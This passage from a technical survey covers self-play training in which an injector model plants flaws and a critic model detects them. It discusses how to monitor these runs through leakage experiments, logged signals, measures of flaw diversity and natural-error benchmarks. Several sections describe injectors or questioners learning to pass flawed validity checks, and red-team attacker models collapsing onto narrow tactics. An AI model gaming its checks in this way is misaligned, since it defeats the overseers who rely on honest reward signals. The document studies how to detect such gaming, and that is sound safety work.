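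In the most useful experiment for monitoring, Pu and colleagues let a chosen share of the invalid tasks through the gate, from 0% to 100%. These runs used self-agreement for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer. At 5% leakage, the training gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy on the same kind of task barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but only 0.004 at 40%.

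That collapse did not show up in an average over several kinds of test, because the average included easier tasks and tasks unlike those in training. At 40% leakage, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70% leakage. The collapse at 40% also came well before the limit from the fixed-task theory, since Youden's index was still 0.6.

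Accuracy also dropped in a run where the leak began late. Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid tasks. Accuracy followed the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run. Oddly, this is much worse than the 0.668 from leaking 5% throughout. Pu and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, so the difference may be chance. If the leak did cause the drop, accuracy showed no damage for about 250 steps after the leak began.

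### What carries over to injectors and critics

The gap measurement applies here unchanged. The people running the training can score a sample of items twice, once with the labels used in training and once with audited labels. In the worked example, evasion is 23% by the training labels and 10% by the audited ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. If the gap grows from round to round, the injector is probably learning to exploit the validity check's mistakes.

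A critic's accuracy on one kind of flaw can collapse while its average over many kinds looks normal, so the advice about averages applies here too.

The leak rates at which Pu and colleagues saw trouble do not apply to the critics in SPC or the code-review system. Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver in their sweep for self-agreement, whereas these critics earn reward for matching a label and so can't score well just by being consistent. The critics are closer to the solver rewarded for the real output, but the sweep was not run with that reward.

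An invalid program in their experiment may have no stable answer, so training on it mostly adds noise. But a harmless edit labeled as an error teaches the critic a specific mistake, which is to flag similar edits. These false alarms show up only if the clean items include such edits.

### Signals to log at every step

Label audits are too slow to run at every step, but four signals cost almost nothing.

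The share of attempted insertions that pass the validity check is most informative when it is logged by stage, because a drop at the build stage means broken code, while a drop at the exploit stage means harmless code. Before the game began, 96% of the code-review injector's changes applied cleanly, 93% of those built, 90% of those passed the tests, and exploits succeeded on 72% of those, for an overall pass rate of 58%. An extra round of training on the injector's own valid changes raised that rate to 70%.

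A questioner's pass rate on validity checks can rise because it produces better items or because it finds items that the checks wrongly accept, and only an audit can distinguish the two. In the smaller of two *Tempo-Zero* models, the pass rate rose from 80.7% to 94.9%, which is evidence that the questioner had learned to pass the checks by one or both of these means.

The critic's flag rate should be logged separately for flawed and clean items. Suppose a critic sees 100 flawed items and 100 clean ones and flags all 200. It catches every flaw, so the injector's evasion rate is zero. But it gets every clean item wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A critic that flags items at random with probability *q* catches a share *q* of the flaws and clears 1 − *q* of the clean items, so its balanced accuracy is also 50% for any *q*.

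Some real models flag almost every step as wrong. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a critic on DeltaBench, a benchmark of long mathematical solutions with human labels. It caught 95.0% of the wrong steps but accepted only 3.3% of the correct ones, for an average of 49.1%. GPT-4o had nearly the same average, 49.9%, but caught 57.9% of the wrong steps and accepted 42.0% of the correct ones. The log should include both rates because the average alone doesn't show whether a critic is giving nearly the same verdict every time or roughly guessing.

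The flag rate also depends on the material. After its first round of play, SPC's critic flagged more steps on PRM800K, as the previous section described, but fewer on DeltaBench, where it caught 49.3% of wrong steps, down from 64.0%, and cleared 68.4% of correct steps, up from 45.9%. A change in the flag rate during training may therefore come from the injector's new material rather than from a change in the critic. Running the critic on a small fixed set of clean items at regular intervals helps to tell the two apart.

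The third signal is the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Separate counts of groups in which all attempts failed the validity check, all evaded the critic or all were caught by it show why the training signal was lost.

The last signal is the clipping rate. Many training algorithms limit how far one update can change the probability of the model's output, and they ignore, or clip, changes beyond that limit. The clipping rate is the share of the output affected by clipping. A sudden rise suggests the model is changing faster than the algorithm can safely handle.

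### Collapse thresholds

Pahwa and colleagues count a run as collapsed if it crosses certain thresholds, and they set an alarm for groups that give no training signal. The diversity score, whose formula is in the next section, measures how different the injector's flaws are from one another.

| Signal | Threshold | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items the critic accepts, over 100 steps | Above 95% or below 5% | Share of clean items |
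| Injector's diversity score, over 100 steps | Below 0.05 | How the score measures difference |
| Clipping rate | Above 50% | Clipping rule and passes over each batch |
| Share of injector groups in which every attempt fails the validity check | Above 25% | Group size |

Copying these numbers to another system would produce false alarms and missed collapses. In the code-review system, 30% of assignments are clean, so a perfect critic accepts about 30% of items. If only 3% were clean, a perfect critic would accept about 3% and be wrongly flagged as collapsed.

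The acceptance thresholds also miss critics that have learned nothing but still vary their verdicts. On PRM800K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caught 85.2% of wrong steps but accepted only 18.6% of correct ones. With equal numbers of each, it accepted about 17% of steps, well inside the permitted range, although its balanced accuracy was only 51.9%. An alarm for balanced accuracy near 50% would catch such critics.

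The pass rate at which the alarm for failed groups sounds depends on how many attempts share an assignment. With two attempts, a quarter of groups fail completely when the pass rate drops to 50%. With eight, the pass rate has to fall to about 16% before a quarter of groups fail completely, so the same alarm would sound much later.

Clipping rates vary the most. Pahwa and colleagues saw rates of 7% to 11% in healthy runs with four passes over each batch, and they note that the rate would be practically zero with a single pass. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the same clipping limit and four updates per batch, and only 0.24% to 0.35% of tokens hit the limit. When they clipped whole responses instead of single tokens, the rate was 8.5% to 15.3%, but training was more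 stable. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off in either version.

New alarm thresholds can be based on each signal's normal range across several short runs whose labels have passed an audit. Changing the group size, the clipping rule or the share of clean items requires measuring those ranges again.

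## Measuring the diversity of inserted flaws

Detecting that an injector has settled on one kind of flaw requires measuring how varied its flaws are. The simplest measures count flaw types and need only a small labelled sample from each round.

### Counting flaw types

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training starts, write a list of flaw types with a short definition of each, plus an "other" category.
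2. In every round, draw the same number of insertions at random from those that passed the validity check.
3. Label the type of each one with a classifier, such as a language model with a fixed prompt. Keep the classifier frozen, because a change in the classifier would look like a change in the injector.
4. Have a person label part of the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, including some items from every type. Then compute the statistics.

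The classifier should label each flaw from the finished step, even if the injector has declared a type. For example, a step that SPC's injector generated as a logical error may contain an arithmetic error instead.

If *p*ᵢ is the share of flaws that belong to type *i*, the Shannon entropy of the mix is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy *H* is 0 if every flaw has the same type, and ln *k* if *k* types are equally common. The effective number of flaw types is exp(*H*), the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. Ecologists measure species diversity in the same way. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a system with a Hill number of *h* is as diverse as one with *h* equally common species.

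The inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², is another effective number. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen flaws share a type, so the index depends mainly on the most common types.

| Mix of five types (%) | *H* | exp(*H*) | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 1.61 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80/5/5/5/5 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 96/1/1/1/1 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

All five types occur in every row, so simply counting the types that turn up would give 5 each time.

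The classifier's mistakes can make the mix look more varied than it is. Suppose the injector produces only calculation errors, and the classifier mislabels 10% of them, spread evenly over the other four types. The measured mix is then 90% calculation errors and 2.5% of each other type, which gives an effective number of 1.6 instead of 1. Complete collapse therefore scores 1.6 with this classifier, and only the hand check can reveal that.

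The effective number of flaw types also depends on how the types are defined. Zou and colleagues checked their injector's wrong solutions for two kinds of easy flaw: sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, and reasoning with an obvious mistake or a hint that gives the error away. With their full method, 92.6% of the solutions had neither. If we counted these solutions as one type and the rest as another, the effective number would be 1.3, close to total collapse. But the 92.6% could contain dozens of kinds of error, or only one. Zou and colleagues wrote their list to catch obvious flaws, so it can't be used to tell how many kinds there are.

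In the code-review system, each assignment names the class of security weakness, so counting classes would measure the assignments rather than the injector. Pahwa and colleagues instead look at how the injector hides the flaw, describing each change on six axes, including its stated purpose and whether it touches several files. In an earlier trial, they used a single weakness class for all 36 rounds, so the effective number of classes was 1 by design. Their entropy score for attack diversity was still 0.85, because the injector varied the framing and form of the flaw. In the main system, the assignments also suggest a value on each of the six axes, so some of that variety comes from them.

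### Measures that need no type list

In a count of flaws by type, an unanticipated kind of flaw shows up only as growth in the "other" category. Embeddings don't require a list of flaw types. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs.

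If flaws of the same type had identical vectors and flaws of different types were always a distance of 1 apart, the mean distance in a large sample would be 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ². This carries the same information as the inverse Simpson index but on a less helpful scale. Two equally common types give 0.50, ten give 0.90 and twenty give 0.95, so the score would barely change if an injector dropped from twenty types to ten.

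The mean distance can also rank a less diverse sample above a more diverse one. Ten equally common types that are each 0.5 apart have a mean of 0.45, which is lower than the 0.50 for two equally common types that are 1 apart.

The Vendi score handles this case better. It starts from a table of the similarities between all *n* items, with 1 for each item compared with itself, and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of this table add up to 1 and describe how the sample divides among independent directions of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

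Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

The Vendi score is 2.0 for the two distant types and 5.3 for the ten closer ones. *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets a score of *m* as the diversity of *m* completely dissimilar items, and in its example the score doubles when the number of distinct groups doubles. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to the other Hill numbers. The version corresponding to the inverse Simpson index is 1/Σ*λ*ᵢ², which equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity over the whole table, so it can be computed without eigenvalues. In practice even unrelated texts have somewhat similar embeddings, so a Vendi score is not a count of flaw types, but it is useful for comparing rounds that share an embedding model and a sample size.

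Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built series of datasets with 10,000 items each and varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how different the categories were. A good measure should rise with each property. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, on all three properties, and graph entropy did best overall. The natural texts in the test covered Wikipedia topics, so the ranking may not hold for small edits to code or mathematics.

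The diversity score in Pahwa and colleagues' collapse alarm is also a mean pairwise distance. For each pair of changes, it adds 0.7 times the cosine distance between their embeddings to 0.3 times the share of categorical features on which they differ. The alarm goes off when the score falls below 0.05, which requires an average embedding distance below 0.071 even if all the features match. Changes to different parts of an application probably differ by more than that just because the surrounding code differs, so an injector could collapse badly without setting off the alarm.

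### Estimating the number of distinct flaws from repeats

Near-duplicates in a sample of flaws give an estimate of how many distinct flaws the injector produces. Arora and Zhang proposed this method in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) for image generators trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It relies on the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday, despite 365 possible dates. Likewise, if a sample of *s* images often contains a duplicate, the generator probably has only about *s*² distinct images. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), Arora and Zhang found that batches of about 400 generated faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces. This estimate is rough, since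 exactly even odds would imply about 115,000.

Counting the duplicates gives a better estimate than checking whether there are any. If *c* pairs match in a sample of *s* flaws, the estimate is

*N* = *s*(*s* − 1) / (2*c*)

A sample of 60 insertions contains 1,770 pairs. If 12 of those pairs are near-duplicates, the injector has about 148 distinct flaws (1,770/12). *GAIT* (2019) automates the matching by counting two items as duplicates when their distance is below a threshold, chosen so that images of real handwritten digits form about ten kinds. (Its formula for expected matches omits the 2 in the denominator, so it is correct only if each pair is counted twice.) For inserted flaws, the threshold could be set using pairs that people have marked as the same or different.

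A few frequently inserted flaws can dominate the estimate. If one flaw makes up 10% of the injector's output, a sample of 20 has a 61% chance of containing it at least twice, however many other flaws the injector can produce. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* treats such unevenness as a training failure in itself, and it is one for an injector too.

### Small samples, source tasks and rewording

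Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, because some rare types are missing from the sample. The shortfall is about (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) for *k* types and *n* labelled flaws. With 20 flaws, an even mix of five types gives an effective number of about 4.5 instead of 5. With 100 flaws, an even mix of twenty types gives about 18 instead of 20. A change in sample size will therefore change the measured effective number even if the injector stays the same.

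The effective number also varies by chance. For the 80/5/5/5/5 mix, a sample of 100 will usually give a value between about 1.75 and 2.7, so a drop from 2.5 to 2.0 between two rounds may be due to chance alone.

The mix of flaws also depends on the source tasks. Suppose an injector always uses a wrong formula in geometry problems and always miscalculates in arithmetic problems. If the source problems are half geometry and half arithmetic, the effective number is 2. If the next batch is 90% arithmetic, it falls to 1.4, although the injector behaves exactly as before. Using the same source tasks for the diversity sample in every round avoids this. If the injector attempts each task several times, the effective number can also be computed within each task. Here it is 1, which shows that all the variety came from the problems.

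Source tasks distort embedding measures in the same way. Embedding the whole altered solution can make the same flaw in two different problems look like two different flaws, so it is better to embed a description of the edit.

Rewording also makes questions look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which one model writes mathematics questions and another solves them. An earlier system, R-Zero, penalised questions for sharing too many words and phrases with others in the same batch. As training went on, the questions increasingly required the same reasoning as others from the same and earlier iterations, even though the falling penalty suggested growing variety.

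To measure the diversity of generated questions, Li and colleagues had a model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compared embeddings of the programs. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels become nearly the same program. They also penalised questions for similarity to stored past questions. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.1% after three iterations of R-Zero and 50.7% after three iterations of the new system, which reached 52.6% after five. The new system also gave the solver old questions to practise on, so the better diversity measure may not account for all of the improvement.

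For inserted flaws, the equivalent step is to rewrite each one as a neutral description without names or numbers, such as "applies a one-time discount to every item". The rewriting model can also make mistakes, such as giving two different flaws the same description, so its output needs to be checked by hand, as the classifier's does. R-Zero's results are another reason to keep at least one diversity measure out of the reward, since a model can learn to satisfy any measure that training rewards.

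### Comparing the mix between rounds

An effective number describes one round at a time. An injector that moves from calculation errors to misread conditions may have the same effective number before and after, so tracking its movements requires a distance between mixes. If *P* and *Q* are the mixes in two rounds and *M* is their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

*D* = √( *H*(*M*) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)] / 2 )

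With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no type in common.

The table compares all pairs of rounds in three invented runs:

- In the drifting run, calculation errors fall from 65% to 45%, 25% and 5%, while misread conditions rise from 5% to 65% in equal steps. The other three types stay at 10% each.
- In the collapsing run, the mix starts even, one type takes 80% in round 2, and the same type takes 96% in rounds 3 and 4.
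- In the returning run, one type has 80% in every round and the others have 5% each. The leading type is calculation errors, then misread conditions, then wrong formulas, then calculation errors again.

| Rounds compared | Drifting | Collapsing | Returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
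| 2 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

In the drifting run, the distance grows with the gap between rounds. In the collapsing run, the late rounds are close together and far from the start. In the returning run, round 4 is far from the rounds just before it but identical to round 1.

The effective number is 2.2 in every round, so it would not show the return. Pooling the rounds would be worse, because rounds 1 to 3 of the returning run have a combined effective number of 4.0, which looks like healthy variety. Any score that covers all the flaws produced so far has the same problem.

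Two samples of 100 flaws from the same even mix of five types will differ by chance, with a distance of about 0.11 on average and more than 0.18 about one time in twenty. Samples of that size are therefore only just large enough to detect the steps of 0.20 to 0.26 in the drifting run. To find the noise level for a particular pair of rounds, the researchers can shuffle the flaws between the two rounds many times, recomputing the distance after each shuffle.

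Pahwa and colleagues applied a similar correction to a different statistic, which measures how much one side's last strategy helps predict the other side's next one. The raw value was 0.24. When they shifted one side's record in time by random amounts, which breaks any real link, the average was still 0.03, so they report the difference, 0.21.

A return to an earlier mix of flaws suggests cycling, but the injector may be making calculation errors again in a much subtler form. Only matches between checkpoints can distinguish the two.

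### Comparing the mix with natural errors

An injector that produces varied flaws is of little use if it seldom produces the flaws that occur in practice, where the critic will be used. The same classifier and type list can label a sample of natural errors, and the Jensen-Shannon distance then measures how far the injector's distribution of flaw types is from the natural one.

This distance can be small even when an injector has collapsed onto one error type, if that type is also the most common natural error. Suppose 60% of natural errors are calculation errors, 25% are misread conditions, and the other three types have 5% each, for an effective number of 3.0. An injector that makes all five types equally often is 0.43 away from this mix. An injector that makes calculation errors 80% of the time, and each other type 5% of the time, is only 0.25 away, yet it produces misread conditions only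 a fifth as often as they occur naturally. Comparing the shares type by type reveals such gaps.

The injector's instructions can make its flaws more like natural ones. Wei and colleagues found that asking for a bug tended to produce trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Asking the injector to delete substantial pieces of code gave better training, and mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes in the project's history worked best. They attribute this to more realistic and varied bugs, but their evidence is the solver's repair scores, not a comparison with the mix of real bugs. Their system also reuses the solver's failed repairs as new bugs, which are natural errors in the sense used here because the solver was trying to write correct code.

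### What makes an injector narrow its range

When Pahwa and colleagues removed the evictions and the bonus for being different, the code-review system became less varied and more prone to collapse. Strategy coverage fell from 5.4 to 3.2 of the six axes. The peer correlation, which measures how similarly two models with the same role score on the same assignment, rose from 0.60 to 0.86. For comparison, repeated attempts by a single model had a correlation of 0.78. The critic's balanced accuracy on unseen applications fell from 64.8% to 63.6%.

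The drop in coverage is the least surprising of these results, because the bonus rewarded differences on the same six axes. The drop in accuracy is more informative. It was small but statistically significant over 12 runs (*p* = 0.02). A single injector-critic pair scored 61.4%, so the population kept most of its advantage without the diversity pressure. The experiment changed both populations at once, so it does not show how much of the loss came from narrower injectors and how much from critics becoming alike. The choice of which models to replace mattered, rather than the method of making replacements. When Pahwa and colleagues kept the evictions and the bonus but replaced evicted models with plain copies of survivors, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

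Injectors also insert a narrower range of flaws when their opponent does not adapt. When Zou and colleagues trained an injector against a fixed rater, 94.6% of its solutions contained obvious mistakes or hints. The rater tended to give high scores to solutions that included an admission of error or started correctly and then went wrong, so the injector learned to write those.

Safety training has produced similar results, with the injector's role played by an attacker that tries to make a chat model misbehave. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares training the attacker alone, against a fixed defender, with Self-RedTeam, the paper's method for training both roles together. The attacker trained alone lost diversity even when it started from varied prompts. It used the same tactic in 86.3% of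 its attacks, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9, compared with 4.6 for Self-RedTeam. The 1.9 must have been calculated from entropy, because with one tactic at 86.3% the inverse Simpson index could not exceed 1.34.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's automated attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies in early experiments with a single defender. Training against many defenders with different strengths made its strategies more varied. They add that attackers trained alone were also more likely to collapse, but do not show those results.

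Training against an adapting opponent does not guarantee diverse attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained both roles together without letting the models reason privately before acting, and that version produced the least diverse attacks.

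## Testing the critic on a fixed set of natural errors

A critic trained on varied, correctly labelled injected flaws can still miss the mistakes people and models make by accident. Running every saved critic on the same set of natural errors and clean items, none of which appeared in training, tests for this directly. Because the set is fixed, changes in the injector cannot make the test easier or harder.

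### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

Inserted and natural errors differ in position, subtlety and frequency, as well as in the mix of types covered in the previous section. SPC's critic judges the altered step and nothing after it, but natural errors usually affect later steps. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad problems. Mistakes tended to start a few steps in. The experts also marked every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, which brought the total to 780 wrong steps (42%).

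Training pushes the injector towards flaws that are hard to see, while natural errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs in ChatGPT's code were less severe and easier for people to catch than bugs inserted by contractors. However, people had already noticed these natural bugs, so they were probably easier to catch than natural bugs in general.

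Injected and natural errors differ most in frequency. At least half of a critic's training items may contain a flaw, but *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones.

Inserted errors can also carry traces of editing, such as a step that is longer than its neighbours or uses a symbol that appears nowhere else in the solution. A critic that relies on these traces will fail on natural errors, which have none.

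One way to look for traces is to train a simple classifier on surface features alone. Pahwa and colleagues tried this with the size of each code change and the number of separate places it touched. The classifier scored 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so those two features were of little use. McAleese and colleagues trained language models to tell whether someone had tampered with code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, but a high score is ambiguous because a model can succeed by finding the bug itself.

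Testing the critic on edited but correct steps separates the two explanations. The injector rewords some correct steps without changing their meaning, and the critic judges them alongside untouched correct steps. If the critic flags 20% of the reworded steps and 8% of the untouched ones, the extra 12 percentage points are a response to editing.

### Early evidence from bug detection

The oldest direct evidence on transfer comes from small bug detectors that are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they tested the same detectors on both injected and natural bugs.

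In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) built BugLab, an early version of the injector-critic game. A selector chose small edits to Python code, such as swapping two arguments or replacing one comparison operator with another, and a detector had to locate and repair them. They tested the detector on randomly inserted bugs, on 2,374 real bugs from public packages, and on the same real code after its developers had fixed it. The table shows results for one of their two model designs. The first two columns give the share of items on which the detector found both the right location and the right repair. The random-bug set includes one unaltered function for every nine altered ones.

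| Training bugs | Random bugs | Real bugs | Fixed code cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Bugs from the trained selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Trained selector plus harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

Supplying new random bugs throughout training added 7.0 points on random bugs but only 1.2 on real ones. Choosing bugs with the trained selector instead of at random added 3.0 points on real bugs but only 0.2 on random ones, so testing only on inserted bugs would have made the selector look useless.

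The detector trained against the selector cleared only 32.9% of the fixed code, down from 47.5%, so some of its extra catches came from flagging more code. But it also got better at ranking code by suspicion, as the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.108 to 0.160.

The selector's mix of bug types did not match the real one. Wrong constants made up 12.4% of the selector's bugs but 3.7% of the real ones, and wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of the selector's bugs but 17.1% of the real ones. The Jensen-Shannon distance, used in the previous section, was 0.24 between the selector's mix and the real one, and the same between the random mix and the real one. Since the selector's mix was no more realistic than the random one, the selector probably helped because its bugs were harder.

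The surplus of wrong constants seems to have harmed the detector. Allamanis and colleagues read 1,000 of its warnings about popular packages and found 19 real bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned constants. Many of these were settings, such as the number of times to retry a network request, for which another value would have been equally valid. They suspect that many of the selector's own edits to constants were also harmless, which would mean they were mislabelled as bugs. The detector apparently learned from these mislabelled examples as well as from the selector's habit of editing constants.

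He and colleagues measured how much of the drop came from the bugs themselves and how much from their rarity. They trained a detector on inserted bugs in which the code uses the wrong variable, and it was nearly perfect on a balanced test of the same kind. When they swapped the inserted bugs for real ones, precision (the share of warnings that are correct) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs caught) fell by 56%, so the unfamiliar bugs mainly hurt recall. Rarity mainly hurt precision, which dropped to 3% when they then added a large amount of clean code.

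They also retrained a detector on BugLab's selected bugs and got a less encouraging result than Allamanis and colleagues had reported. It flagged 50.6% of functions with real wrong-variable bugs, compared with 36.3% for a detector trained on random insertions. But when the detectors also had to locate the bug, the first succeeded on 15.5% of these functions and the second on 15.8%. The published precision figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 15% to about 24% of clean functions. Requiring the critic to locate bugs therefore reveals when it is flagging more buggy functions without getting better at finding the bugs in them.

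Inserted bugs were still useful. A detector trained on just the 626 real wrong-variable bugs never flagged anything. Training on inserted bugs first and real bugs second raised precision from 3.4% to 64.8%, though recall fell from 35.4% to 13.7%.

CriticGPT showed a similar mixture of transfer and overfitting in 2024. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. That difference is hard to interpret, because the human critics also did better on the natural bugs. Overfitting shows more clearly in the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which learned to omit many error types that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, that version still had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with comparable training. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds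 of bug.

### Building the test

The natural errors should come from several models, including those whose work the critic will review. Sampling the models' output at random and labeling all of it is best, because collections of known errors contain only the ones somebody noticed. For example, the real bugs in Allamanis and colleagues' test had survived the developers' own testing and were fixed later, and a security advisory exists only because someone found the weakness.

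Labelling takes the most work. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators the official solutions and put the labels through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Even experts can't settle every item. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) judged only 222 of their 319 medical items reliable enough to use.

The labelling rule also has to be explicit. *Hard2Verify* uses a strict rule that counts a correct deduction from a wrong premise as wrong, and a critic that isn't given this rule will lose points for applying a different convention. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes the rule in its prompt for Hard2Verify.

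Clean items should come from the same authors as the flawed ones, in similar proportions. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 in *Hard2Verify*, only 4 were entirely correct. A critic that rejected everything written in this model's style would judge 68 of the 72 correctly without checking any mathematics. Reporting results separately for each author exposes this shortcut.

The items then need to be split into a development set for choosing checkpoints and a sealed set for the final report. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%. On 400 items, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The bias is usually smaller because checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes, but only a set that played no part in the choice avoids it entirely.

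Dividing the items at random can put the same mistake in both the training and test sets, because two functions from one project, or two solutions to one problem, can share it. He et al. divided their real bugs by repository, using half for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for a blind test. Pahwa et al. went further and kept four whole applications, and all of the public benchmark they used, out of both training and selection.

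Zou and colleagues did neither. They tested their critic on errors from its own injector, and they chose the injector checkpoint whose errors were hardest to correct. GPT-4o corrected 67.0% of those errors with the trained critic's diagnoses, up from 35.6% with its own diagnoses. This is a large improvement on one injector's errors, but it does not show whether the critic is any better at natural errors.

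Natural-error sets also become less useful over time, because stronger models make different mistakes and published items end up in training data. Pandit and colleagues used problems from competitions held in 2024 or later, which delays contamination but does not prevent it. When a new set replaces an old one, running the same few critics on both shows how much of any change in scores comes from the new items.

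### Which benchmarks still tell critics apart

Public benchmarks can supply part of the test, but several contain errors that somebody made on purpose.

| Benchmark | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions by GPT models | Natural |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 mathematical solutions by 12 models | Natural |
| DeltaBench | Long solutions by reasoning models such as R1 and QwQ | Natural |
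| PRMBench | Correct PRM800K solutions that a model altered | Inserted |
| FindTheFlaws | Medicine, science, mathematics, code, law and the constructed language Lojban | Mixed |
| VulnGym | Published security advisories in 23 code repositories | Natural |
| Hard2Verify | 200 olympiad solutions by three leading models of 2025 | Natural |
| VerifierBench | Advanced mathematical proofs written by models | Natural |

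Scores on ProcessBench are a poor guide to performance on harder material. Pandit and colleagues report that the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* at finding the first wrong step. ProcessBench is still useful for small models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used it to compare reward models trained in different ways, and its new method beat ordinary supervised training by 9.2%.

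These scores are harmonic means of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a critic that is accurate on only one kind scores low. On single steps in *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an ordinary average of 54.3% and a harmonic mean of 18.4%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 10% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics in general accepted nearly every step.

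Locating the first wrong step is a better task for comparing strong checkpoints than judging whole solutions, where a strong critic has little room to improve. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when it judged whole solutions, but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026), which tested late-2026 models, used the whole-solution score for this benchmark.

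In FindTheFlaws, models were also better at detecting errors than at explaining them. The best models of mid-2025 reached an F1 score of 0.98 on whether a Python solution was correct, level with experts, and Recchia and colleagues found that models matched or beat their human baselines on most of the collection. In one subset, the models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real problem 40% of the time and experts did so 26% of the time, so some of those items may be ambiguous.

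VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), was hard for the leading models of July 2026. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 73% of invalid ones, but its rejection rate fell to 55% under a stricter score that also checks the critic's analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best harmonic mean on the stricter score, at 65.1. Newer models have probably raised that, but it left plenty of room for improvement. The benchmark was less useful for ranking the leading models, because most of them scored between 60 and 65.

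VulnGym can be too hard for a small critic. Pahwa and colleagues' best critic found 1 of the 31 hardest advisories, and the same model before training found none, a difference that could easily be luck. On the 110 easiest, training raised the share found from 5.5% to 17.3%, which is a far more useful comparison. A development set should therefore contain mostly items that the current critic gets right only some of the time, with a few harder ones for later.

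### Reading SPC's scores by item type

SPC's critic improved on average after each round on both PRM800K and DeltaBench, but its separate results on wrong and correct steps were less steady.

| Critic | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | PRM800K: correct steps cleared | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
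| After round 1 | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On PRM800K, the average rose only from 71.0% to 72.8% in the first round, because the critic had mostly become more likely to flag steps as wrong. After the successful version of the second round, in which the injector played against the older critic, the critic was better than the starting model on both correct and incorrect steps.

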